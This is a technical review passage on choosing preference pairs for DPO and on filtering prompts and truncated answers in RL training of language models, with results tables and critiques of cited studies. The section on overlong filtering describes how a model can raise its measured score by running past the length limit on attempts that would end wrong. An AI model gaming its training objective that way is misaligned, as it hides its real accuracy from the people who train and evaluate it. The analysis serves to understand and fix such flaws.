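| Samples per prompt | 2 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 31.86% | 45.23% | 46.88% | 42.98% | 43.11% | 42.01% |

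Increasing the number of samples from two to five improved the model a lot, but going beyond 20 made it worse. The training loss kept falling as the number of samples rose, so it could not be used to judge the model's quality.

One model lost two points between 5 and 200 samples, but the decline was less clear in the other three. The Llama and Mistral base models barely changed, going from 16.58% to 16.82% and from 16.03% to 15.86% respectively. Mistral-Instruct rose from 30.96% to 33.49%, although it scored higher at an intermediate number of samples.

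### Seven positions and 21 pairings

To find out which side of the pair was at fault, Xiao and colleagues took 200 answers to each prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation (sd) of their scores. They then picked seven answers: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven answers form 21 pairs, so there were 21 datasets, and each starting model gave rise to 21 trained models, 84 in all. These are the length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent:

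| Rejected ↓ Chosen → | −2 sd | −1 sd | mean | +1 sd | +2 sd | highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowest | 25.42 | 32.22 | 37.72 | 39.20 | 42.63 | 43.11 |
| −2 sd | | 29.58 | 38.79 | 44.94 | 48.18 | 48.12 |
| −1 sd | | | 31.34 | 43.71 | 47.73 | 47.79 |
| mean | | | | 36.00 | 47.81 | 47.69 |
| +1 sd | | | | | 34.63 | 38.14 |
| +2 sd | | | | | | 25.94 |

In the last column, the chosen response is always the highest-scoring answer. Moving the rejected response from the lowest score to two standard deviations below the mean raised the win rate from 43.11% to 48.12%. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, which is four or five answers in 200, so the rejected response moved only from the worst answer to roughly the fifth worst. The same change gained 3.7 points on the Mistral base model, 2.3 on the Llama base model and 0.7 on Mistral-Instruct.

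Training on pairs of answers with similar scores worked badly. When the preferred answer scored 2 sd above the mean and the rejected one 1 sd above, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached only 34.63%. When the highest-scoring answer was preferred over one at +2 sd, it reached 25.94%, barely above its score before training. Xiao and colleagues found that the loss hardly fell in this second case, which suggests that the model couldn't learn to tell the two answers apart. The loss fell furthest when the highest-scoring answer was paired with the lowest.

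They conclude that the rejected response should lie at −2 sd. But in the Llama-Instruct column, the results for −2 sd, −1 sd and the mean differ by at most half a point. The standard error of a win rate near 48% on 805 questions is roughly 1.8 points if each question is a plain win or loss, and the team trained only one model per setting. The better evidence for −2 sd is that it came first in the "highest" column for all four models, beating the next best position by 0.3 to 2.3 points. The evidence against using the lowest answer is weaker for Mistral-Instruct, where it came a close second, than for the other three models.

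Two further checks used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the first, rejected responses at −3 sd and −4 sd gave 44.10% and 43.61%, about the same as rejecting the lowest answer. This is expected, because 200 draws from a normal distribution contain on average only 0.3 values below −3 sd, so the answer nearest to that point is often the lowest. In the second, with 400 samples, pairing the highest answer with the lowest gave 42.01%, and pairing it with the answer at −2 sd gave 49.09%.

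Xiao and colleagues argue that the lowest-scoring answer works badly as the worse answer of a pair because the model overfits to outliers. The highest and lowest of n normally distributed scores lie roughly 2·sd·√(2 log n) apart, so the gap widens as n grows. They argue that the DPO loss then saturates and leaves little to learn from. But they put the difference in reward scores into the loss, and plain DPO doesn't use those scores. A simpler explanation that fits the observed loss curves is that the worst of 200 answers is often so bad that the model can lower the loss by avoiding obvious failures, and learns little about what makes an answer good.

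### The lowest of five

The seven positions are only meaningful with a large number of samples, so Xiao and colleagues propose a rule that works with fewer. The chosen response is the highest-scoring of all n samples, and the rejected response is the lowest-scoring of five random ones. With n = 5, this is the same as the usual rule. As n grows, the chosen response improves while the rejected one stays about as bad as before.

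They describe the lowest of five as an effective proxy for −2 sd. For normally distributed scores, this isn't accurate:

| Samples | 5 | 20 | 27 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lowest score, in sd below the mean | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

The lowest of five samples has a probability of 1 − 0.977⁵, or about 11%, of falling below −2 sd. The expected minimum reaches −2 sd at about 27 samples. The approximation √(2 log n) is meant for large n. At n = 5 it gives 1.8, which may have made five samples look closer to the −2 sd target than they are.

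The rule can still work, because the rejected response doesn't need to lie exactly at −2 sd. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the highest answer with one at −1 sd did almost as well as pairing it with one at −2 sd. On the two Mistral models, the −1 sd pairing was more than two points worse, so the lowest of about 27 answers, or the fifth lowest of 200, might be a better rejected response.

With the lowest-of-five rule, all four models improved as n rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop between 100 and 200 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With Skywork, a different reward model, the win rate also rose with n and then levelled off. Training didn't harm scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. On GSM8K, for instance, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 75.1% before training and 77.3% after training with n = 200.

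The benefit of many samples is smaller against an outside baseline. Xiao and colleagues followed the set-up of an earlier study by Meng and colleagues, which reported a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% for ordinary highest-over-lowest DPO with five samples. Xiao and colleagues got 45.23% when they ran the same recipe. Their best figure for comparison is 49.1% with 400 samples, which matches their result for a rejected response at −2 sd, not the lowest of five. Their lead over the earlier study is therefore 0.9 points, with 80 times as many samples. The lead is larger without the length correction (50.2% against 47.5%) and on Arena-Hard, another test with a judge model (37.3% against 35.2%).

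### The case for the chosen response

The disagreement about pairs is partly a matter of describing the same choice in different terms. A pair has a chosen score, a rejected score and a gap between them, and any two of these determine the third. If the chosen response is fixed, a wider gap means a lower-scoring rejected response. The substantive question is whether to put effort into finding a better chosen response or the right rejected one.

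Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue for the chosen response. They suppose that, for a given prompt, chosen responses come from a distribution π_w and rejected ones come independently from another, π_l. For any two responses y₁ and y₂, the data then contain "y₁ over y₂" in proportion to π_w(y₁)·π_l(y₂), and the reverse in proportion to π_w(y₂)·π_l(y₁). DPO matches these frequencies exactly if β·Δ(y) equals log π_w(y) − log π_l(y), up to a constant. The trained policy is therefore

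π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π_w(y) / π_l(y)]^(1/β)

The result doesn't require human or automatic preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pan and colleagues draw two conclusions from it. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to π = π_w, so DPO learns to produce responses no better than the chosen ones. If two sets of rejected responses differ only where chosen responses are rare, the ratio is small there in both cases, so the trained policies are similar. For example, replacing H with different gibberish would hardly change the trained policy.

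With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a response twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected has its probability multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling. The policy then concentrates on the responses most typical of the chosen side, and its responses can be better on average than the chosen ones. Doubling a response's frequency among the chosen has the same effect as halving it among the rejected. The formula breaks down for correct-over-wrong pairs, because no response can occur on both sides. The ratio is infinite for correct answers and zero for wrong ones, so the loss has no finite minimum and the outcome depends on when training stops.

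A different theorem in the same work covers a case in which the rejected responses really do drop out. The chosen responses are fixed, perhaps written by people or a stronger model, and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the current policy. When β is small, the weight on each pair stays close to one half, so the average gradient is approximately

−(β/2) · ( average of ∇log π over chosen responses − average of ∇log π over rejected responses )

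For samples drawn from π itself, the average of ∇log π is zero because probabilities sum to one. This leaves only the chosen term, which is the gradient of ordinary imitation training. A smaller term, of order β², penalises distance from the reference model. Pan and colleagues tested this by comparing DPO with imitation training on UltraFeedback prompts, where the length-controlled win rates were 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for imitation. On a smaller dataset, they were 19.0% and 18.7%.

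The cancellation depends on not filtering the rejected responses, because the average is zero over all the policy's samples but not over the lowest-scoring of five or over wrong answers only. This is consistent with the maths experiment by Pang and colleagues, where training with wrong answers as the rejected responses worked much better than imitating the correct answers, though their loss also included an imitation term.

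Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, fix the other side of the pair. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model and ask where the rejected ones should come from so that DPO arrives at a desired policy π*. Their answer is

π_l(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π_ref(y) / π*(y)]^β

Replacing π_w with π_ref in Pan and colleagues' formula and solving for π_l gives the same expression. So under the same mathematics, either the chosen or the rejected responses can be decisive. If the chosen responses are no better than the model's usual output, all the information about what to improve has to come from the rejected ones.

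If π* is the best policy for the KL-penalised reward at the same β, the expression simplifies to π_ref(y)·exp(−reward). In the example, we draw the rejected response from the eight answers with weights exp(−reward). H gets 86% of the weight because its score is far below the others, while G gets 4% and D less than 1%. This theory therefore gives no reason to avoid outliers. It assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that there is enough data to cover every response, and under those conditions a pair like A over H does no damage.

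### The case for the margin

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, recommend pairs with a large margin in two respects. The reward scores should be far apart, and the current policy's probabilities should differ widely in the same direction. Their theorem treats the policy as a softmax over a finite list of responses, with pairs drawn uniformly from that list, and gives an upper limit on the smallest gradient reached during training. The limit contains the factor

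1 + γ·c₀

where c₀ is a number between −1 and 0, and γ reflects the share of pairs that have both kinds of margin. A larger share lowers the limit, which they read as faster convergence.

A small gradient, however, only means that training has little left to change. The DPO gradient gives little weight to pairs that the policy already separates well, so training on a dataset full of them would converge quickly but teach the model little. The theorem is about the speed of convergence, not the quality of the final model.

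The last step also contains a slip. To favour large-margin pairs, Su and colleagues multiply the probability of sampling each one by a factor μ, which they place between 0 and 1. A factor below 1 makes these pairs rarer than under uniform sampling, and the new limit, with 1 + μ·γ·c₀, is then higher than the old one. The stated conclusion requires μ to be above 1.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct argument for wide margins. It shows that a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often in the data than the model currently predicts, and that the change is proportional to the difference. At the first step, the model predicts 50% for every pair. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, A beats H 99% of the time and D only 55% of the time. The difference is 0.49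 against H and 0.05 against D, so the pair with H produces a change about ten times as large.

But that advantage exists only when labels are noisy. The pair of A and D then gives a weak push on average, because 45% of its labels favour D. The filters described here always label the higher-scoring answer as the better one, so A wins every time against both D and H, and the difference is 0.5 in each case. The margin then has no effect on the size of the first step. It still affects the risk of a wrong label, since the reward model is more likely to rank two answers wrongly when their scores are similar.

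Kim and colleagues' work mainly supports the case for good chosen responses. According to their theorem, responses that never occur in the data get no update, so the data must include good ones, and the gradient is stronger when good responses are more frequent. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* contains nearly the same theorem, but the two papers share two authors, so they aren't independent support. The theorem also doesn't hold literally for language models. In Kim and colleagues' own experiment, training on a single pair also raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one.

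### What the experiments support

Pan and colleagues tested their view on an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They collected five responses to each prompt, mostly from existing datasets and other models, and ranked them with a reward model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts. The model scored 12.7% before DPO.

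| Rank of the response that varies | Best response as chosen, rejected varies | Worst response as rejected, chosen varies |
|---|---|---|
| Best | – | 36.5% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Worst | 36.5% | – |

Changing the chosen response moved the result by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by 2.9. Training on a poor chosen response can make the model worse even when that response is correctly labelled as the better of the two. On the smaller dataset, training on "low over worst" pairs cut the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 74.3% to 66.5%.

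In another experiment, they separated quality from the gap. At a roughly constant gap, better pairs improved the win rate by 7.1 and 8.7 points in two comparisons. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 reward points added 1.4 points to the win rate, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8. (A third set of comparisons shows gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from a wider gap, supposedly at constant chosen quality, but the average chosen scores differ there, so part of the gain may come from quality.)

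The rejected response still mattered. When Pan and colleagues drew 10% of the data from pairs whose rejected responses were sampled from the model being trained, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a bigger gain than any change in the rejected response's rank produced. With poor chosen responses, the same 10% share added only 1.9 points. The source of a rejected response may therefore matter more than its score, which favours the iterative cycle, where the model writes both responses itself.

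Xiao and colleagues' grid tests the dispute in that setting, since all its responses come from the model being trained. Keeping the gap at two standard deviations and raising both answers together improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38.79% to 43.71% and then to 47.81%. The two base models also improved at each step. So the quality of the pair matters at a fixed gap, as Pan and colleagues claim. Keeping the chosen response at +2 sd and lowering the rejected one gives a different pattern:

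| Rejected response | Llama base | Llama Instruct | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 sd | 15.86% | 34.63% | 11.23% | 21.90% |
| mean | 18.55% | 47.81% | 16.66% | 26.75% |
| −1 sd | 18.85% | 47.73% | 17.48% | 30.54% |
| −2 sd | 19.45% | 48.18% | 18.09% | 32.62% |
| lowest | 14.82% | 42.63% | 15.33% | 30.91% |

A gap of one standard deviation is too small for all four models. Widening it to two brings a large gain, 13 points for Llama-Instruct, but widening it further adds less than two points for three of the models. All four then perform worse when the rejected response is the lowest of 200. The gap therefore mainly needs to exceed a minimum. Pan and colleagues probably saw little effect from it because their five responses came from different sources and were usually far enough apart already, whereas the best few of 200 answers from a single model are nearly equal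 in quality.

Mistral-Instruct fits this pattern less well. It gained almost six points as the gap grew from two to four standard deviations (sd), and at a fixed gap of two it did best with the chosen response at +1 sd, not +2 sd. Its training used a β of 0.1, ten times the value for the other three models, so the difference may come from the loss setting rather than the model.

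## Dropping whole prompts and unfinished answers

A verifier can supply preference pairs only when a group contains both correct and wrong answers. If all eight answers in the running example had been correct, there would have been no wrong answer to use as the rejected one. Iterative DPO with a verifier therefore automatically skips a prompt for that round if its answers are all correct or all wrong. A reward model can still rank eight correct answers, so it has no such built-in filter.

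### Which prompts survive

If the model solves a prompt with probability p and the n answers are independent, all of them are correct with probability pⁿ and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The prompt survives with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Answers per prompt | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
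| 30 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

A prompt is most likely to be kept when p, the model's chance of answering it correctly, is 0.5. This likelihood falls towards zero as p nears 0 or 1, so the filter favours prompts of medium difficulty. Sampling more answers per prompt weakens this bias, and *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) describes the loss of signal from uniform groups, where the answers are all right or all wrong, as an artefact of undersampling.

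The overall tilt also depends on what the filter does with the groups that survive. Take a training set with equal numbers of prompts at three solve rates and eight answers to each. The expected make-up of the training data is then as follows:

| Filter | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| DPO, same number of pairs per surviving prompt | 18% | 52% | 30% |
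| DPO, every correct-over-wrong pair | 12% | 65% | 23% |
| DPO, same number of pairs, human-written solution added | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| RAFT, every correct answer | 3% | 34% | 62% |

Using every pair strengthens the tilt towards prompts of medium difficulty, because a group of n answers yields n(n − 1)·p(1 − p) pairs on average. With n = 8, that is 14 pairs at p = 0.5 but only 2.7 at p = 0.05. Pang and colleagues add a human-written solution, which keeps groups in which every sampled answer is wrong, so only the easy prompts lose weight. RAFT instead favours easy prompts, because it trains only on correct answers and most of those come from prompts that the model already solves.

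*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how many updates each prompt contributed to after filtering, in GRPO runs with groups of eight answers. Easy prompts contributed to an average of 5.26 updates per run, learnable ones to 3.13, and the hardest ones, which improved little, to 2.14. But missing updates don't fully explain why hard prompts improve slowly. Each of the 156 prompts in the analysis contributed to an update in at least one of the five runs, and 35 improved slowly even though they contributed to at least as many updates as the average learnable prompt.

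A prompt's solve rate changes as the model learns, so a prompt dropped in one round may return in the next. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, warn against deleting prompts permanently, because nobody would notice if the model forgot how to solve them. They also point out that generating a group that is later dropped takes as much compute as generating a useful one. One method they survey, GRESO, uses each prompt's past rewards to skip those likely to give uniform groups. It needed up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts, with almost no change in accuracy.

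### Seven methods on the same maths problems

DPO always drops uniform groups, so testing the filter's effect requires a method that can also train on them. Xiong and colleagues used Reinforce, which gives every correct answer a coefficient of +1 and every wrong answer −1. They call the version that drops all uniform groups *Reinforce-Rej*.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct on prompts from Numina-Math, which has about 860,000 problems ranging from Chinese school exercises to olympiad questions. In each round, the current model generated four answers of up to 4,096 tokens each for 1,024 prompts. With only four answers, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time has about a 19% chance of being kept.

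The comparison included *RAFT++*, which keeps the same answers as RAFT but changes how the model trains on them. Each round involves more than one update, so the answers come from a slightly outdated model. RAFT++ corrects for this by weighting each token by its current probability divided by its probability when sampled, and it clips the weight when it moves too far from 1.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 16 answers to each test problem. The columns for single tests show results for the Qwen model.

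| Method | Math500 | Minerva Math | Olympiad Bench | Qwen average | LLaMA average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 76.0 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 48.8 | – |
| RAFT | 77.4 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 79.0 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | 80.1 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 80.2 | 44.9 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 81.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 56.3 | 28.4 |
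| Reinforce-Rej | 81.9 | 44.2 | 43.1 | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Dropping uniform groups raised Reinforce's average by 2.5 points on Qwen and 4.3 on LLaMA, which brought it level with GRPO. Xiong and colleagues report that Reinforce-Rej stayed closer to the initial model relative to the accuracy it gained. The top three methods on Qwen differ by 0.1 to 0.3 points, which is too little to rank them.

These results only partly support the claim that selection matters more than the algorithm. RAFT and RAFT++ use the same filter but different losses. On Qwen, changing the loss added 3.8 points, more than the prompt filter added to Reinforce. On LLaMA, it added 1.7 points, less than the prompt filter did. Iterative DPO finished last on Qwen, even though each of its pairs needs one answer the verifier marks correct and one it marks incorrect, which excludes uniform groups. But it ran on a different codebase,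 so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the DPO loss.

Using Qwen2.5-Math is a further weakness. *Prompt replay* (2026), a study of reusing prompts in GRPO, warns that this model family improves too easily and that findings on it often don't carry over to other models. The LLaMA results are therefore a more useful check, and the prompt filter helped there too.

### Removing all-wrong and all-correct groups separately

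Xiong and colleagues then tested the parts of the filter on the LLaMA model and plotted the training reward. Removing the all-wrong groups from Reinforce brought the largest gain, while removing only the all-correct ones did little. Removing both gave slightly better reward and steadier policy entropy.

They suggest that all-wrong groups produce noisy and misleading gradients. If a group has four answers and all are wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of all four but has no correct answer to make more likely. The lost probability shifts to other answers, and on a hard problem most of those are wrong too.

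On average, though, these gradients are not misleading. For one prompt, the expected sum of Reinforce gradients over n fresh answers is 2n·∇p, which points towards a higher solve rate. The all-wrong groups contribute

n·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹·∇p

to that sum, because lowering the probability of wrong answers leaves more for correct ones. With p = 0.05 and n = 4, this is 43% of the total. Dropping all-wrong groups therefore discards a good part of the useful gradient along with the noise. If the filter still helps, the likely reasons are that single groups are very noisy and that several updates on the same answers break the assumption of fresh samples.

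The curves may also be misleading because they show accuracy on training data. If they count only the prompts that survive filtering, removing all-wrong groups would raise the measured accuracy and removing all-correct groups would lower it, even if the model learned nothing. The held-out scores confirm a real gain from removing both kinds, but they don't cover removing only one kind.

### Does the filter explain GRPO's success?

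Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce to this filter. GRPO applies it implicitly by subtracting the group's average reward from each reward, which gives every answer a coefficient of zero in a group whose rewards are all equal. They argue that scaling the rewards has little effect.

The paper's "Mean Zero" variant is hard to reconcile with this. It is Reinforce with the group average subtracted, so it also gives uniform groups a coefficient of zero and should have improved as much as the version that removes them. Instead, the reward didn't improve and the KL divergence from the initial model grew.

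The variants also differ in how they treat mixed groups:

| Variant | Four wrong answers | One correct answer, three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce | −1 each | +1, and −1 each |
| Mean Zero | 0 | +1.5, and −0.5 each |
| Reinforce-Rej | removed | +1, and −1 each |
| Reinforce-Rej with division by standard deviation | removed | +1.15, and −1.15 each |
| GRPO | 0 | +1.73, and −0.58 each |

GRPO is Mean Zero plus division by the group's standard deviation. If GRPO works well and Mean Zero doesn't, that division must matter, at least after the average has been subtracted. Yet adding the division to Reinforce-Rej made little difference. Either the effect of the division depends on whether the average is subtracted, or the differences between runs are partly chance. A version that removes uniform groups and subtracts the average from the rest would help to distinguish these explanations, but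 it isn't among the six variants.

Giving a uniform group zero coefficients also differs slightly from removing it. The group still counts towards the batch average, which makes the update smaller. This probably matters little, because the AdamW optimiser largely cancels a constant change of scale. If the loss includes a KL penalty, the group also continues to pull the model towards the reference. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that the KL term dominated the updates when training on 190 problems for which 512 sampled answers had been either all correct or all wrong.

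*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) attributes GRPO's success to clipping instead. On GSM8K with a small Qwen model, removing the division by the standard deviation left performance nearly identical to GRPO's, while Reinforce without clipping collapsed. These results make the failure of Mean Zero look more like a feature of one set-up than a general rule. But clipping can't explain why Reinforce trailed GRPO in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, because their Reinforce loss already included it.

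### Filtering within GRPO

If zero coefficients already have most of the filter's effect, explicitly removing uniform groups from GRPO should add little. *DAPO* (2025) introduced the standard method for removing them, dynamic sampling, which discards uniform groups and samples new prompts until the batch is full of mixed ones. In *Reinforce-Ada*'s comparison, DAPO scored 45.9% and GRPO with four answers per prompt scored 45.3%. Methods that kept sampling answers to difficult prompts generally did better than either.

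Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, also found only small differences between DAPO and GRPO. With 16 rollouts per prompt, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model scored 34.05% with DAPO and 34.01% with GRPO, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 47.5% and 46.9%. During GRPO training, the smaller model produced no correct answer to 33.6% of the problems. Replacing all of those takes roughly 1.5 times as many prompts, since 1/(1 − 0.336) ≈ 1.5.

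The same study tested giving uniform groups a small weight instead of none. It replaced the group's average reward with (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c of the n answers are correct and rewards are 1 or 0. For eight wrong answers, the average becomes 0.1 instead of 0, so training makes each of them slightly less likely. Accuracy was 32.2% with this change and 31.8% without it. The gain may be chance, but there is no sign that a small penalty on all-wrong groups does harm. The damage in Xiong and colleagues' Reinforce runs may therefore have come from the size of the penalty, since every wrong answer counted fully in those runs.

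Filters can also rank prompts by how much their rewards vary and keep only the highest-ranked. With a verifier, the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), so this again favours prompts of middling difficulty. *RAGEN-2* (2026) applied such a filter to language models that act over several turns in simple games. It generally helped, and filtering whole prompts worked better than filtering single attempts. But in FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a grid safely, the filter lowered GRPO's performance by 5%. All the prompts had similar variance, so the filter mainly reduced the amount of data. Its advantage also disappeared when 80% or more of the game's transitions were random, because the variance then reflected luck more than the quality of the model's choices.

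### Correct answers to easy prompts

Removing some of an easy prompt's correct answers is milder than dropping the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested this as part of AERO, their scheme for getting more out of a fixed number of rollouts. AERO samples eight answers per prompt, then a limited number of extra answers, mainly for prompts with no correct answer. If some but fewer than half of a prompt's answers are correct, it keeps all the correct ones and an equal number of wrong ones. If at least half are correct, it normally keeps everything.

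The argument for equal numbers is a theorem about the size of the GRPO gradient. For c correct and m wrong answers, the upper limit on its squared length contains the factor

c·m / (c + m)²

which is largest when c = m. With one correct answer and seven wrong ones, the factor is 0.11, and discarding six wrong answers raises it to 0.25. For hard prompts, this kind of discarding worked well. Without it, training took 19% longer per step and accuracy was 34.0% instead of 34.5%.

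Zhang and colleagues then applied the same rule to the easy prompts. For example, the filter discarded two correct answers from a group with five correct and three wrong. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy fell from 0.345 to 0.332, while training time barely changed, from 19.1 to 19.0 minutes per step. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts also barely changed, from 61.2% to 61.0%.

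The study reports no significance test for this comparison. Elsewhere in the study, a gap of 0.5 points on the same model had a p-value of 0.28 and one of 2.4 points had a p-value of 0.004, so a gap of 1.3 points is suggestive but not conclusive. The theorem gives little reason to expect a benefit here anyway, since going from five against three to three against three raises the factor only from 0.23 to 0.25. The theorem also concerns the size of the gradient, and a larger gradient isn't necessarily more useful. The correct answers still contain information about how to solve the problem reliably, though they may look redundant because the model already solves it most of the time.

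### Answers that run out of space

Training scripts cut answers off at a maximum length. A truncated answer usually contains no final result, so a verifier marks it wrong. *DAPO* argues that this can punish sound reasoning just for being long. Leaving truncated answers out of the loss, which the paper calls overlong filtering, made training more stable and improved performance.

In later studies, the filter's effect depends on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which trained a maths model in stages with increasing limits, found that the filter helped at 8,000 tokens but hurt at 32,000. A likely reason is that a short limit cuts off many good solutions, whereas an answer still unfinished after 32,000 tokens has often gone wrong. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that filtering helped with short and medium-length reasoning but did little for very long reasoning, and that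 it led to longer answers when the limit was 20,000 tokens.

The filter can also make truncation more common. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, studied this in PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward. An answer's coefficient is roughly its reward minus that prediction. They compared three runs of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 programming problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens:

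- Without a filter, the reward collapsed repeatedly.
- With truncated answers discarded from the updates of both networks, the reward on finished answers rose, but the share of truncated answers approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low.
- With truncated answers discarded only from the policy's updates, truncation was lower and the overall reward was the highest of the three, though it dropped sharply around step 160.

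Discarding from both networks changes what the training maximises. The critic sees only finished answers, so it learns V, the average reward among finished answers. The policy's average update is then

average over finished answers of (reward − V) · ∇log π

Zhou and colleagues show that, with an accurate critic, this is exactly the gradient of

(total probability-weighted reward of finished answers) / (probability of finishing)

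The division comes from averaging over finished answers only. The numerator and denominator both depend on the policy, and differentiating the denominator produces the subtraction of V. Training therefore improves the answers that finish but does not directly reward finishing more often.

Suppose a model finishes 80% of its answers to a problem and 60% of those are correct, so its overall accuracy is 48%. Another model finishes only 20%, of which 90% are correct, for an overall accuracy of 18%. The filtered objective counts only finished answers, so it scores the second model higher, at 90% against 60%. A model can therefore improve its score by running over the limit on attempts that would have ended in a wrong answer.

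Keeping truncated answers in the critic's training restores some incentive to finish. In the example, if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong or truncated one earns 0, a critic trained only on finished answers predicts 0.6. Correct answers then have a coefficient of 0.4 and finished wrong ones −0.6, which average to zero over the finished answers. Including truncated answers in the critic's training lowers its prediction to 0.48, so the coefficients become 0.52 and −0.48, and their average over the finished answers rises to +0.12.

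This repair wasn't enough to keep training stable. On maths problems with an 8,192-token limit, discarding unfinished answers from both networks' updates again increased truncation and lowered scores. Discarding them only from the policy's updates worked at first, but training later collapsed. The best score with this method on AIME24, a competition test, was 60.7%, compared with 64.1% for PPO without a filter. Two of three repeated runs on the programming problems also collapsed. EasyPPO therefore also changes the critic's training, giving less weight to prompts with very variable rewards and using smaller batches. None of its three repeated runs collapsed.

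The same effect can occur without a critic, depending on when the filter acts. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tested a rule that removes truncated answers before calculating the group's average. The share of truncated answers rose and overall training accuracy fell, while accuracy on finished answers kept rising. In a group with three correct answers, two finished wrong ones and three truncated ones, filtering before averaging gives a mean of 0.6, and the coefficients of the finished answers sum to zero. Filtering afterwards gives a mean of 0.375 and a sum of about +1.1, which favours finishing.

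A more selective filter can avoid part of the problem. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, found that discarding all truncated answers made performance rise quickly and then decline. Discarding only some, and still penalising truncated answers that were repetitive or already incorrect, made training more stable and improved the final result.

None of these truncation experiments used DPO, but filtering responses for DPO involves a similar choice. If the script discards truncated answers before forming pairs, no pair trains the model to prefer a finished answer over an unfinished one. If the script treats truncated answers as wrong, they can become rejected responses, and some pairs will then train the model against reasoning that was sound but too long.

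## How a poor pair upsets the DPO update

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two changes in log-probability, so a badly chosen pair can make the good answer less likely and a third, unscored answer more likely.

### Two outcomes with the same loss

Take the pair "A over D" with β = 0.1, and suppose that A starts with a log-probability of −45 and D with −47. Training could end in either of these ways:

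| | A (chosen) | D (rejected) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −45 | −47 | 0 | 0.69 |
| A rises, D falls | −40 | −62 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Both fall | −55 | −77 | 2 | 0.13 |

If A's probability rises, A ends up about 150 times more likely than before. If the probabilities of both responses fall, A ends up 22,000 times less likely, yet the loss is the same. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the second outcome likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

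Lowering the rejected response's probability is also the easier way to widen the gap. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give the example of a chosen response with probability 0.4 and a rejected one with probability 0.1. Raising the chosen response to 1, the maximum, adds 0.92 to the gap in log-probabilities. The rejected response's log-probability can fall without limit, and every tenfold drop in its probability adds 2.3. Raising the chosen response to 0.9 and halving the rejected one widens the gap by 1.5, whereas halving the chosen response and cutting the rejected one to 0.001 widens it by 3.9. Long answers start much further below 1, so a chosen one has more room to rise, but its probability still cannot exceed 1.

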